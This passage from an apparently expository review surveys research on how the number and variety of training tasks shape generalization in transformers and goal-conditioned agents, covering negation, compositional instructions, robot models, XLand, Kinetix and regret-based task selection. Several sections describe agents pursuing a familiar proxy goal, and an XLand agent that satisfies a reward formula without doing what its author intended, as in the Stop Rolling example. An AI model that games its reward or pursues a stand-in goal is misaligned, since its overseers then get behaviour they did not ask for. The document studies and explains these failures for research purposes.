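How many rules are too few depends on the width of the cap. A small set of rules that fills a narrow cap densely leaves large gaps in a wide one, and networks trained on few rules spread over a wide cap did badly even on new rules inside it. More rules can fill those gaps, but a network trained on a very narrow cap did not generalize to the other side of the sphere, even after seeing millions of rules.

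Specializing had some benefit. Inside a narrow cap, with only a few examples, the specialized networks predicted better than ordinary least squares, a general method that is ridge regression without the shrinkage.

The angle stayed at about 120° when the experimenters changed the number of dimensions or layers. It rose to about 135° when the answers were noisy or yes-or-no. With nonlinear rules, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how they sampled the rules. All these tests kept the same type of rule as in training. Goddard and colleagues cite other work in which transformers largely failed when the type of relation between inputs and answers changed, even after varied training.

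In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) also replace the task count with another measure of diversity, the number of directions that the groups of training tasks don't share. In their model, this kind of diversity speeds up training and explains why networks appear to generalize beyond the training distribution.

### Following written rewriting rules

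A goal-conditioned agent usually receives a description of its goal rather than worked examples. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) tested a setup closer to this in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*. Their transformers received a rule, such as "replace *an* with *o*", and a string, such as "banana", and had to apply the rule to the leftmost match, giving "boana". The transformers were tested zero-shot on rules absent from their training.

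Every training set had a million examples, but the number of instructions they covered varied. Networks trained on fewer than 300 instructions never generalized to new ones, even with more than 3,300 examples of each. Networks trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each instruction had only a handful of examples. The change came sharply at around 400 instructions.

In a variant, some strings didn't contain the letters to be replaced, and the right response was to copy those strings unchanged. Networks trained on few instructions copied every string when given a new rule. They scored perfectly on the strings that should be copied, so a test with only those strings would have missed the failure.

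When a few instructions account for most of the training examples, a network can effectively be training on fewer instructions than the set contains. In the experiments, this imbalance made networks trained on 1,000 instructions much less accurate, because many of the instructions hardly appeared. Networks trained on 10,000 or more lost little accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also restricted the kinds of string a rule could involve. One family used repeated letters (aaabbbccc), another used repeated patterns (abcabc), and a third used mirrored patterns (abccba). As with the caps, training on many instructions from a narrow range didn't prepare the networks for a wider one. Networks trained on a single family could apply new rules from that family but scored zero on less restricted rules. Combining the first two families didn't help, but combining all three did, provided there were more than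 500 instructions.

### Mixed data for natural instructions

The same researchers then tested language models on ordinary requests. In *ONLY-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model on 20,000 examples. Trained on code alone, the model averaged 64.2% on four programming tests. Replacing 2,000 of the code examples with general instructions raised the average to 67.1%, slightly above the 66.4% it reached with 75,000 code examples. Replacing 5,000 raised it to only 64.5%.

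They also fine-tuned a general-purpose model, Mistral-7B, on maths, code and logic problems, with or without general instructions from a dataset called OpenOrca.

| Training data | Examples | Average, all tests | Instruction-following test | Average without that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, code and logic | 20,000 | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| Half of that, half general | 20,000 | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
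| Maths, code and logic | 80,000 | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quantity, and the overall averages support this. But training on 20,000 mixed examples gave a higher average than training on 80,000 narrow ones only because of the instruction-following test, and the larger narrow set did better on the other tests. These experiments vary the mixture of subjects instead of the number of distinct instructions, so they don't show whether natural instructions have a threshold like the one for strings.

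### Why the counts don't transfer to agents

The threshold was about 2,000 rules per dimension in one version of the regression problem and about one rule per dimension in another. It was a few hundred instructions in the string experiments. The counts available for an embodied agent are smaller still, at 6, 40 and 100 words. Each number depends on the network, the amount of training, the noise and how the experimenters defined a threshold.

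For an agent, it's often unclear what to count. A regression task has a known number of weights, so the ratio of rules to dimensions is meaningful. Nobody knows how many dimensions the requests people might make of a household robot have. Raventós and colleagues note a similar problem with language, where it is unclear how to divide text into tasks.

The networks also never had to act. Training gave them the correct answer for every prediction, and a wrong answer didn't change the next input. But an agent that turns the wrong way sees a different room, and it may have no experience of getting back. An agent that learns from rewards may also never discover how to reach some of its training goals, and it would learn little from those goals even though they count toward the total.

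## Following new combinations of known words

People can give a household robot far more commands than anyone could train one by one. Just 50 verbs and 1,000 nouns make 50,000 commands like "lift the pencil". But an agent could obey all of them after learning those 1,050 words, if it learned what each word contributes. If "find a pencil" has taught it which object "pencil" names, and "lift a mug" has taught it what to do with an object once it gets there, it has nothing new to learn for "lift a pencil". Researchers call correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts *combinatorial generalization*.

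An agent can also learn each sentence as a separate label for one behaviour, like the robots that used an instruction to look up a stored movement. Such an agent has nothing to guide it when a sentence is new.

### From finding to lifting, and from lifting to putting

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, tested which of the two an ordinary network learns. Their agent has no special component for combining words. One network processes the image, another reads the instruction word by word, and a third, which has a memory, uses both results to choose an action. The agent sees a simulated 3D room in first person and learns from rewards. It has 26 actions for moving, looking, and gripping and turning objects.

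In the lifting experiment, the room contained two objects in random positions. The agent received a reward for finding or lifting the one in the instruction, and the episode ended without reward if it chose the other. It learned to find 43 objects but to lift only 31 of them. The experimenters then asked it to lift the other 12, mostly vehicles such as a bus and a helicopter, and it did so almost perfectly. It did equally well when it had learned to lift every object by colour ("lift a green object") and was then asked to lift objects by name.

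The putting experiment added a bed and a tray. The agent learned to lift 28 small objects and to put 18 of them on the bed or the tray. When asked to put the other 10 there, it succeeded over 90% of the time.

Training in the lifting experiment covered most of the possible combinations, about 74 of the 86 verb-noun pairs. In a smaller version of the putting task, the agent practised putting three objects and only lifting seven others, and its accuracy at putting those seven was 63%. Hill and colleagues point out that lifting in this simulator hardly depends on an object's shape. A real robot has to grip a vase and a racket differently, so it could understand "lift a vase" and still drop the vase.

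### Learning "not" from 6, 40 and 100 objects

The negation experiment directly varied the number of training goals. The room again held two objects, and the instruction was either "find a box" or "find not a box", which meant finding the other object. The agent learned the positive instruction for every object but the negated instruction for only some. The test used negated instructions for eight held-out objects.

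| Objects negated in training | Share of all objects | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 43% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 83% | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 93% | 0.91 | 0.78 |

When an agent is told to find something that is not a racket, and must choose between a racket and another object, it will always be right if it understands "not", right half the time if it guesses, and always wrong if it follows only the noun. A score below 0.5 therefore can't come from guessing alone. Hill and colleagues report that after training on six objects, the agent was more likely to go to the named object than to the correct one. It had learned "find a racket" as a training goal, and it tended to collapse onto that familiar goal, pursuing it even when told to find something else.

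The tendency was not strong, though. An agent that followed the noun in one trial out of five and guessed in the rest would also score 0.40, and the study's table gives no margins of error. Averages can also hide this kind of failure. An agent that negated half the words correctly and did the opposite for the other half would score 0.5, the same as one that guessed.

Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent learned "not a box" as a list of the other training objects. With six objects, the list has five entries, and using it gives a perfect training score. But if neither object in a test room is on any list, the agent can rely only on the noun, and it has learned to approach whatever a noun names.

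Practising negation with more objects clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether the number of objects mattered or their share of all the nouns. The held-out set stayed at eight, so both rose together.

Recent robot models show a much stronger version of the same failure, because their training usually contains no negation. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, built ten simulated scenarios with matching positive and negated instructions. After training on only positive instructions, π0.5 followed 92.8% of the positive ones and 2.6% of the negated ones. In one example, the robot has to put any food except the chips on a plate, and the other options are a hamburger and fries. Choosing at random would satisfy that instruction two times out of three. Since π0.5 has the skills to follow positive instructions but almost never follows negated ones, it is probably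 going for the object it was told to leave. This would also explain why it usually completed a task even when the instruction said "do not".

### Viewpoint and visual variety

Hill and colleagues also changed the agent's surroundings but kept the number of goals the same. They built a flat grid-world version of the smaller putting task and trained five agents in each setting.

| Setting | What the agent saw | Accuracy on held-out objects |
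|---|---|---|
| Grid world | The whole room from above | 0.40 |
| Grid world | A small area centred on the agent | 0.60 |
| 3D room | A first-person view | 0.63 |

Most of the advantage of the 3D room therefore came from the viewpoint. When the view moves with the agent, an object one step to its left always appears in the same part of the image, so the agent doesn't have to learn the same movement separately for every part of the room. Limited vision didn't explain the advantage, because agents with a centred view large enough to show the whole room scored 0.64. When the agents with the fixed view failed, they either put the wrong object on the bed or ran out of time without acting decisively, so the score of 0.40 includes different kinds of failure.

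Seeing each object from many angles may help too. In a task with instructions such as "find a red ball", an agent that walked around scored 1.00 on new pairs of colour and shape. A nearly identical network that had to pick the left or right object from a single still image scored 0.80. The still-image network also did slightly worse in training, perhaps because it saw the objects only from a distance.

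Robot experiments have since varied the surroundings on a larger scale. The paper introducing *π0.5* (2025) compared models trained on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, with the same number of different samples for every model. The more locations the training data covered, the more often the robot picked the object named in its instruction.

More scenes don't always help with new objects, however. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared training on one object in eight scenes with training on eight objects in one scene each. Varying the scene worked 6.6 percentage points better in new scenes, while varying the object worked 9.4 points better for new objects. Training on one object in several scenes also made policies worse at handling new objects than they were before. As the number of scenes grew, performance on new objects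 recovered with one of the two training methods but not with the other. The extra locations in the π0.5 experiment presumably contained different objects as well, which would explain why the two results differ.

### Choosing which combinations to train

In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of training instructions while keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed. A simulated robot arm had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible instructions. Every object, container and button appeared somewhere in training.

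| Training instructions | Loss on training instructions | Loss on held-out instructions | Success on held-out instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3% |

The loss on training instructions hardly changed, so nobody could have predicted from it that the robot trained on four instructions would fail on nearly all the others.

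With four training instructions, each object can appear with only one container and one button. The robot can then choose the button from the object's name, so a new instruction that pairs them differently gives it conflicting cues. Wang and colleagues counted how many of a new instruction's three pairs (object and container, object and button, container and button) had occurred in training. For a given number of training instructions, the robot generally succeeded more often when this count was higher.

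Sixteen instructions are enough to include every pair exactly once. One way to choose them is to number the objects, containers and buttons from 0 to 3, take all 16 pairs of object and container, and give each pair the button whose number is their sum, subtracting 4 if the sum is above 3. Training on a set of this kind gave 78.2% success on the 48 held-out instructions, while training on all 64 gave 78.6% overall.

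The robot trained on four instructions had learned useful skills but couldn't use them to follow new instructions. After fine-tuning with one demonstration of each of the 64 instructions, its success on the instructions missing from the first stage rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. A new network trained on the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. Fine-tuning included those instructions, so the 54.7% isn't a zero-shot result, but one demonstration of each would hardly have been enough to teach the movements from scratch.

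Adding more demonstrations of the same tasks helps less reliably. In *RoboTalk* (2026), a study of robots that coordinate by communicating, success on the training tasks kept rising with more examples per task, but success on held-out tasks fell at 90 and 120 examples before peaking at 150. *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models* (2026) instead automatically generates demonstrations of recombined tasks, and reports significantly better results on unseen combinations.

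### Building the rules of combination into the agent

If the designers know how the parts of an instruction combine, they can put that rule into the network and train only the parts. Denil, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2017), in *Programmable Agents*, did this for a simulated arm that reaches for blocks. Its goal is a logical formula, such as "near a block that is red and a cube". A small detector for each property gives every block a score between 0 and 1, and fixed formulas combine the scores:

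not(x) = 1 − x, and(x, y) = xy, or(x, y) = x + y − xy

Suppose one block scores 0.9 for red and 0.9 for cube, and another scores 0.1 for red and 0.9 for cube. For "red and a cube", the products are 0.81 and 0.09, so the first block is the target. For "a cube and not red", they are 0.09 and 0.81, so the second block is the target. The agent learns the detectors from the rewards for reaching the right block, without labels for the properties.

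Denil and colleagues trained agents on three of the four combinations of two colours and two shapes. A standard network failed completely on the fourth, although it could learn all four when trained on all of them. The programmable agents that trained successfully could also reach the fourth block, and could follow instructions containing "not", a word that never occurred in training. By comparison, the agent without built-in logic reached only 0.78 on held-out negations after practising on 100 objects.

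A standard network can handle new combinations of colour and shape if it trains on enough others. When Hill and colleagues trained ordinary agents on 96 of 100 combinations, accuracy on the other four was 0.91 in a grid world and 0.97 in a 3D environment. The experiments differ in many ways, but together they suggest that built-in structure can replace many training examples when it matches the task.

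The structure also has drawbacks. Training the programmable agents was often unstable. They received a separate description of each block, including its colour and shape, and could use only a fixed list of properties and one relation, "near". A request to stack two blocks would have required new components.

Wang and colleagues show that structure can help with one task and make another impossible. They gave a policy only the part of the instruction for the current step, such as the name of the button, and used perfect information to identify that step. In the task with objects, containers and buttons, this policy did well on new combinations even after sparse training, because irrelevant words could no longer mislead it. In a second task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction specified a container only for the second object. The structured policy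 couldn't see that part of the instruction while placing the first object, so no amount of training could teach it which container to avoid. A policy that read the whole instruction chose the wrong container less often on held-out instructions when its training covered every pairing of the first object with the second object's container.

Some recent methods add structure to an already trained robot model. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) uses a separate module to locate the requested object and guide the arm to a nearby position similar to those in the demonstrations. The original policy then takes over. This raised the success rate on new combinations by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75 on a real robot, without retraining. The method needs accurate object positions and a policy that already has the required skill.

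To handle negation, Li and colleagues added small layers that detect a negated instruction and shift its internal representation towards that of an acceptable positive one, such as "place the fries on the plate". This raised π0.5's success on negated instructions from 2.6% to 88.5%, almost the same as after training on demonstrations of negated instructions. Success was 55.7% when a separate language model rewrote the instructions instead. Li and colleagues trained the layers on a given list of negated instructions, so the result doesn't show that the robot would understand "not" with a noun outside that list.

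An agent can also see unfamiliar combinations. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) studied states that combine familiar elements in new ways, such as a pedestrian and a tree appearing together when a car has only encountered them separately. In a driving simulation, a value-based learner gave these states about the same values as familiar ones, which the researchers interpret as a sign of memorizing. A policy that imitated successful runs using a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into planned behaviour, handled the new combinations better. More data of the same kind wouldn't have included these combinations, so the researchers argue for a more expressive policy instead.

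### New objects, scenes and instructions at once

Researchers now test large robot models on several kinds of novelty at once. In *RDT2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on over 10,000 hours of people doing household tasks with a handheld gripper in more than 100 homes. They tested it zero-shot on robots, objects, scenes and instructions that were all absent from training. For these tests, they bought new objects, used three new laboratory scenes, and removed any test instruction that also appeared in training.

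The model could do simple tasks under these conditions, including picking up an object described in free-form language and placing it where instructed. Liu and colleagues describe the success rate as "not high" but consider the result important because the training included no robot data.

These tests are broader than Hill's, but they provide less evidence about how the model combines words. A newly bought cup may look much like the cups in the training data, and removing identical sentences still leaves close paraphrases. Three of the five tasks (wiping the table with any cloth, pressing any button and shaking any object) don't require the robot to choose a particular object by name. Because everything was new at once, the success rates can't show which kind of novelty caused a failure. They also don't show whether the robot reached for the requested object and missed or reached for a different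 one.

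## Generating training goals by program: XLand and its successors

People wrote or demonstrated most of the robots' training instructions, and the time this takes limits how many a robot can practise. A program can produce goals far faster, as long as it can also check whether the agent has achieved them. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind built such a program. They trained an agent on about 700,000 games in a simulated 3D world called XLand, then tested it on games it had never played.

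### A goal that a program can score

An XLand player sees a walled landscape in first person and can carry black, purple or yellow cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs around it. Goals consist of *predicates*, statements that are true (1) or false (0) at any moment, such as "I am near a yellow sphere". The relations near, on, see and hold, along with their negations, yield about 200 predicates. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal.

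One of the researchers' examples is: hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. Let h be 1 if the agent is holding a purple sphere, n if it is near a yellow sphere, s if it sees the opponent, and o if the opponent is holding the yellow sphere. The program multiplies the predicates in each option, adds the options and caps the total at 1:

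r = min(hn + ns(1 − o), 1)

| State | First option, hn | Second option, ns(1 − o) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent empty-handed by the yellow sphere, opponent in view and also empty-handed | 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |
| The same, but the opponent has picked up the yellow sphere | 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

In the second state, the agent could earn reward again by picking up a purple sphere and staying close to the opponent. An episode has 900 steps and gives a reward of at most 1 per step, so the return can't exceed 900. The reward is used to train the network, but the agent can't observe the reward while acting, so it has to judge from what it sees whether it has achieved its goal.

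### Worlds, games and co-players

A task has three parts. The *world* is the terrain and the starting positions, the *game* is a list with one goal for each player, and the *co-players* are the policies that control everyone else. Each player sees only its own goal. By the researchers' lower bounds, there are more than 10^18 possible goals with three options of three predicates each, more than 10^37 two-player games with such goals, and more than 10^16 possible layouts for a world of 9 by 9 tiles.

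These numbers multiply, so 100 worlds, 1,000 games and 5 sets of co-players make 500,000 tasks. Tasks with the same goal can require different behaviour. If the goal is to hold a purple or a yellow sphere, the agent should go to the nearer one in an open room, but it may have to take the yellow one if a co-player has taken the purple one.

The 500,000 tasks contain only 1,000 games, though, so the agent learns to interpret at most 1,000 goals of its own. Combining these games with different worlds gives the agent practice at each goal in many scenes. Because the program draws worlds and games separately, the agent can infer almost nothing about its goal from the scene, unlike in the robot datasets, where each scene had its own task. The evaluation worlds also contain all 12 combinations of colour and shape, so there is always a familiar object that could distract the agent from the one it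 needs.

XLand has only about 200 predicates, so the average predicate must have appeared in at least 3,500 of the 700,000 training games. A held-out XLand goal is therefore usually a new combination of predicates the agent has already practised many times.

### How the network reads the goal

The network processes the agent's view with a memory that has no access to the goal. A separate part turns the goal into a list of numbers, which the network uses to select the relevant contents of that memory. It does this for the whole goal and for each of its options, and estimates the future reward for each. If an option's estimate is higher than the whole goal's, the network acts on that option.

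This design relies on the fact that a goal made of options joined by "or" is worth at least as much as any one of them, because an extra option can only add rewarding states. The trained agent's estimates satisfied this condition about 90% of the time. In one episode, the agent was taking a black pyramid to an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Its estimate for another option, putting the pyramid near a yellow sphere, rose sharply, and it took the pyramid there instead.

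Another part of the network predicts whether each predicate in the goal is currently true, and training corrects those predictions directly. The agent therefore had two kinds of help that most goal-conditioned agents lack, a built-in structure for "or" and direct feedback on what the predicates mean.

### Selecting tasks and training in generations

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Before training on a task, XLand runs ten episodes with the agent and ten with a policy that acts at random. It keeps the task only if the agent seldom scores highly, the agent reliably does better than the random policy, and the random policy does badly. For example, one setting would reject any task in which the agent scored above 450 in any of its ten episodes. Another would require the agent to beat the random policy by at least 2 points in all ten.

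Thresholds that work early in training may not work later, so Stooke and colleagues trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds. If one agent clearly outperformed another, a copy of it with slightly altered thresholds replaced the weaker one.

To compare agents, they divided each agent's score on each game by an estimate of the best achievable score, then compared percentiles of the results. The 10th percentile, for example, is the score that an agent equals or exceeds on 90% of games. One agent replaced another only if it scored at least as high at every percentile they compared and higher at one or more. They didn't compare percentiles above the median, so an agent couldn't make up for widespread failure by excelling at a few games. Suppose agent A scores 1 on 60% of games and 0 on the rest, while agent B scores 0.55 on all of them. A has the higher average and median,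 but B has the higher 10th percentile (0.55 compared with 0), so neither would replace the other.

Each new generation of agents began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, a step called distillation. That agent also became a co-player. The first two generations earned reward whenever their goal changed from unsatisfied to satisfied or back, which encouraged them to explore. Later generations earned the ordinary reward.

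| Best agent of | Test tasks with some reward | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

Scores can exceed 100% because the estimate of the best score came from a fixed set of earlier agents.

Removing task selection had the largest effect, lowering the 10th-percentile score by about 65% in a setup like that of the third generation. Replacing population training with eight fixed settings lowered the score by about 20%, and also replacing the goal-reading network with a simpler one lowered it by roughly a further 30%. Agents that started from scratch with the full method earned some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Without task selection or the reward for changes, agents learned no meaningful policy.

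All these scores come from held-out tasks, but they don't show that selection improves generalization itself, because an agent that wastes most of its training on impossible tasks will also be worse at the training goals.

### Held-out games and familiar goals

The researchers generated the test set first, combining 1,678 pairs of world and game with seven sets of co-players to make 11,746 tasks. They used a separate validation set to compare agents during training, and excluded from it any games and worlds within a certain distance of the test set. They also checked that training tasks didn't duplicate tasks in either set. The final agent earned at least some reward in all but a few percent of the test tasks. The researchers examined the remaining tasks and concluded that no human could solve them either. Some required making an opponent hold an object, for example, and in one a simulation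 bug had put the object out of reach.

However, a held-out game does not always give the agent a held-out goal. The agent never played hide and seek in training, but it played games in which its own goal was to see the opponent and the opponent had some other goal. As the seeker, it therefore had a familiar goal and an unfamiliar opponent. One of Stooke and colleagues' measures of the distance between two games averages the distances between the players' goals. By that measure, two games can be far apart only because the co-player's goals differ, even though the agent never sees the co-player's goal.

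They also wrote 42 games by hand, many of which the generator would rarely or never have produced. The final agent averaged 585 of a possible 900 points on these games. In Capture the Flag, a player earns reward while both its own cube and its opponent's are on its home floor. The fourth-generation agent could reach the opponent's cube but often got lost on the way back, while the fifth-generation agent usually returned with it. By the definitions used here, the earlier agent was pursuing the goal faithfully but lacked the skill to finish.

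### Whether some reward shows that the agent understood

Earning reward in a single step is weak evidence that an agent understood its goal. If the goal is for the opponent not to see the agent, an agent that stands still earns reward whenever the opponent looks away. In the spheres example, an agent that knew only "go near the yellow sphere" would often earn reward by the second option, because the opponent would sometimes come into view empty-handed. The agent would have collapsed onto a simpler familiar goal, yet the task would count as a success. The second-generation agent earned reward in 91% of test tasks even though its training had also rewarded it for undoing its goals.

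The hand-made game Stop Rolling shows how an agent can follow a formula without doing what the formula's author had in mind. The agent earns reward while it isn't holding a purple sphere and the sphere isn't touching the red floor at the bottom of a slope. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward while it was in the air. The fifth-generation agent followed the same formula by throwing the sphere up the slope and blocking it with its body.

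The trial-and-error behaviour is better evidence. In one task, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other, which it could do by placing the purple cube between them. It first pushed all three together, looked at them, and then rearranged them for several dozen seconds. At around 50 seconds it happened on a correct arrangement, looked again and stopped moving the cubes. It couldn't observe the reward, so something it saw must have made it stop. Stooke and colleagues could also tell from the network's internal activity whether the agent was in a rewarding state, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%.

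This suggests that the agent was better at recognizing success than at planning for it. Shuffling objects until it recognizes success is enough if random rearrangements succeed often enough and mistakes are reversible. But in games where the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach its target, it fell in and couldn't get out. Its training worlds had contained no such traps.

To test more directly how the agent used its goal input, the researchers changed the goal partway through an episode in 500 tasks with single-predicate goals. This had never happened in training. The agent did almost as well as when they also erased its memory at the change, as if a new episode had begun. An agent that kept pursuing its first goal would have done worse. The test covers only the simplest goals, so it provides little evidence about whether the agent takes in every part of a formula with nine predicates.

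### Fine-tuning on the hand-made games

Stooke and colleagues also trained the agent for another 100 million steps, about half an hour, on each of a selection of the hand-made games. It averaged 39% of the 900-point maximum before this training and 77% after. Agents trained from scratch for the same half hour averaged 9% and in most cases earned nothing.

One of these games required the agent to lead a co-player onto a particular floor. The co-player followed the agent, so the agent only had to walk there itself. It never did so zero-shot, but it succeeded consistently after fine-tuning. By Shah and colleagues' provisional definition, an ability that appears after so little tuning was already present. Before fine-tuning, the agent could clearly walk to a floor, but it had not learned that walking there would bring the co-player along.

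### Larger task pools and a second attempt

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand with rules for how objects transform. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they touch. The program can hide these rules, so the agent has to discover them. The agent gets several trials at a task and remembers earlier ones. On more than 80% of the test tasks, its score rose when it had more trials.

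Unlike the first XLand agent, this one observes its past rewards, so success on a later trial is weaker evidence that it understood the goal. It may have learned from earlier trials which actions are rewarded. Only the score from a single trial is zero-shot in the sense used here, and even then the agent can react to rewards during the trial.

The researchers compared two pools of training tasks:

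| Pool | Worlds | Games | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Large | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

Agents trained on the large pool scored higher on held-out tasks, especially the harder ones. The larger of the two networks gained more. The large pool has 125 times as many tasks, but 10 times as many games and 12.5 times as many worlds. Since a game includes both a goal and its transformation rules, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of goals. It also rests on a single training run for each condition, though the researchers say results varied little between runs.

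The agent could have practised at most about a twentieth of the tasks in the large pool. The main single-agent version trained for 100 billion steps, and each episode lasts at least 75 steps, so it played at most 1.3 billion episodes. Its success on new tasks had to come from practice with the parts that make up the tasks.

Even 25 billion tasks can leave out a skill. One hand-made task requires the player to use one object as a tool to move another. People could solve it but the agent couldn't, and Bauer and colleagues note that this situation is extremely rare in XLand. In early tests with human demonstrations, the agent sometimes did remarkably well, but the demonstrations did not overcome the limits of its training tasks. Bauer and colleagues also varied the complexity of the tasks while keeping the size of the pool constant, and found that simple tasks could limit the benefit of larger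 networks.

### Many tasks with the same goal

In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) generated tens of millions of tasks with the same goal. Each task is a two-dimensional scene of circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters, where the agent must make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The scene might contain a walking machine, a catapult or a pinball table. Because the goal never changes, Kinetix can test whether varied practice teaches physical skills that carry over to new scenes, but not whether an agent can interpret a new goal.

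After training on random scenes, the agent solved most of the small hand-designed levels zero-shot and some of the medium ones. Its progress on the large levels was slow and uneven. Matthews and colleagues suggest that complex random scenes are more often impossible to solve, so fewer of them are useful for training. The generator could in principle have produced any of the hand-designed levels. Fine-tuning the agent on particular levels worked much better than training a new one, and the fine-tuned agent solved some levels on which a new agent made no progress.

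A program generates the training tasks in both XLand projects and in Kinetix, but SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for commercial video games, also practises tasks it generates itself.

### Which tasks to sample

Each of these projects discards most of the tasks its generator produces, but by a different rule. Kinetix selects levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Bauer and colleagues compared uniform sampling with an XLand-style filter and with prioritized level replay (PLR), which keeps an archive of tasks on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of what is possible. The filter and PLR both did far better than uniform sampling, and PLR did best, especially when the agent had many trials.

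PLR estimates *regret*, which is the best achievable return on a task minus the agent's own return. Learnability and regret can rank tasks very differently when an agent is competent but has the wrong goal. Suppose the mouse from the cheese mazes always heads for the top-left corner, and reaches it half the time in a hard maze. The last column of the table replaces the best achievable return with the best return the mouse has ever achieved on that level, which an algorithm can usually observe.

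| Level | Learnability | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, easy maze | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese in the corner, hard maze | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheese elsewhere, never yet reached | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, reached once by accident | About 0 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse can learn that it has the wrong goal only from levels with reachable cheese elsewhere, and learnability gives those levels almost no weight. XLand's filter would also reject them, because the mouse would not reliably do better on them than a random policy. A rule designed to skip hopeless tasks can thus skip the tasks that would correct a wrong goal. True regret distinguishes hopeless tasks from these useful ones, and estimated regret does so once the mouse has succeeded by luck.

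Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether selecting levels by regret prevents goal misgeneralization, as it should in theory. Their *minimax expected regret* objective scores a policy by its regret on the worst possible distribution of levels, instead of its average return on a fixed distribution. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, including any it meets after training.

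If levels with the cheese outside the corner are rare enough, ordinary training can produce a mouse that always goes to the corner. That mouse's worst-case regret is close to 1 no matter how rare those levels are, so minimax training that stops near the optimum can't produce it.

Real algorithms only approximate this objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with PLR and ACCEL, which also makes small edits to the levels in its archive. They ran each with the estimated regret and with the exact regret, which a program calculated for each maze. In different runs, between 0.001% and 10% of the levels distinguished the true goal from its stand-in. They also tested 0% and 100% for comparison.

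When the cheese was usually in the corner, both regret-based methods worked with 1% distinguishing levels, a tenth of what ordinary training needed, and some versions worked with fewer. In most of the experiments, these methods chose the distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would have. Agents trained using ACCEL with exact regret pursued the true goal in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished it.

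The methods failed when their estimates of regret were poor. In the environment with keys and chests, training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The reward comes from chests, but an agent that has learned to value keys keeps collecting more than it can use. When there are few chests, it seldom gets a high return by luck, so its best past return is lower than what is possible, and its regret is underestimated. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse in this environment than ordinary training. Poor estimates may also explain why neither PLR nor ACCEL did better than random sampling in Matthews and colleagues' preliminary tests on physics tasks, many of which the agent never solved.

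PLR can't replay a level that the generator has never produced, so it failed when the generator always put the cheese in the corner. ACCEL could learn the true goal even from that generator, but only if its edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

The agents in this study saw only the grid and received no goal input. For an agent that does receive a goal, each level would have to pair a scene with a goal, and the same argument would apply if the algorithm could choose among all such pairs and score them correctly. XLand's generator can produce these pairs for any goal that is a formula built from its predicates. It can't produce "keep the mug away from the cat" unless someone adds a cat, so selecting by regret can't prepare an agent for that request.

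## Reaching new start and goal pairs from pieces of known routes

XLand's agents practised each goal from many starting points. A robot that learns from a fixed set of recorded routes gets only the start and goal pairs in those recordings. If the household robot has recordings only from the hall (A) to the kitchen (B) and from the kitchen to the garage (C), it has to join parts of those routes to get from the hall to the garage. Joining parts of known routes to reach a goal from a start never paired with it in training is called *stitching*.

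### Covering every start and goal without covering every pair

A maze with n locations has n(n − 1) pairs of different start and goal locations, so a maze with 100 locations has 9,900 pairs. A hundred training trips can use every location once as a start and once as a goal and still cover only about 1% of the pairs.

Whether those hundred trips are enough to work out the rest depends on how they connect. If each trip leads to the next location around a loop, joining them end to end gives a route for all 9,900 pairs. If the trips instead go back and forth between 50 separate pairs of neighbours, joining them gives no new pairs, even though both sets have the same number of trips, starts and goals.

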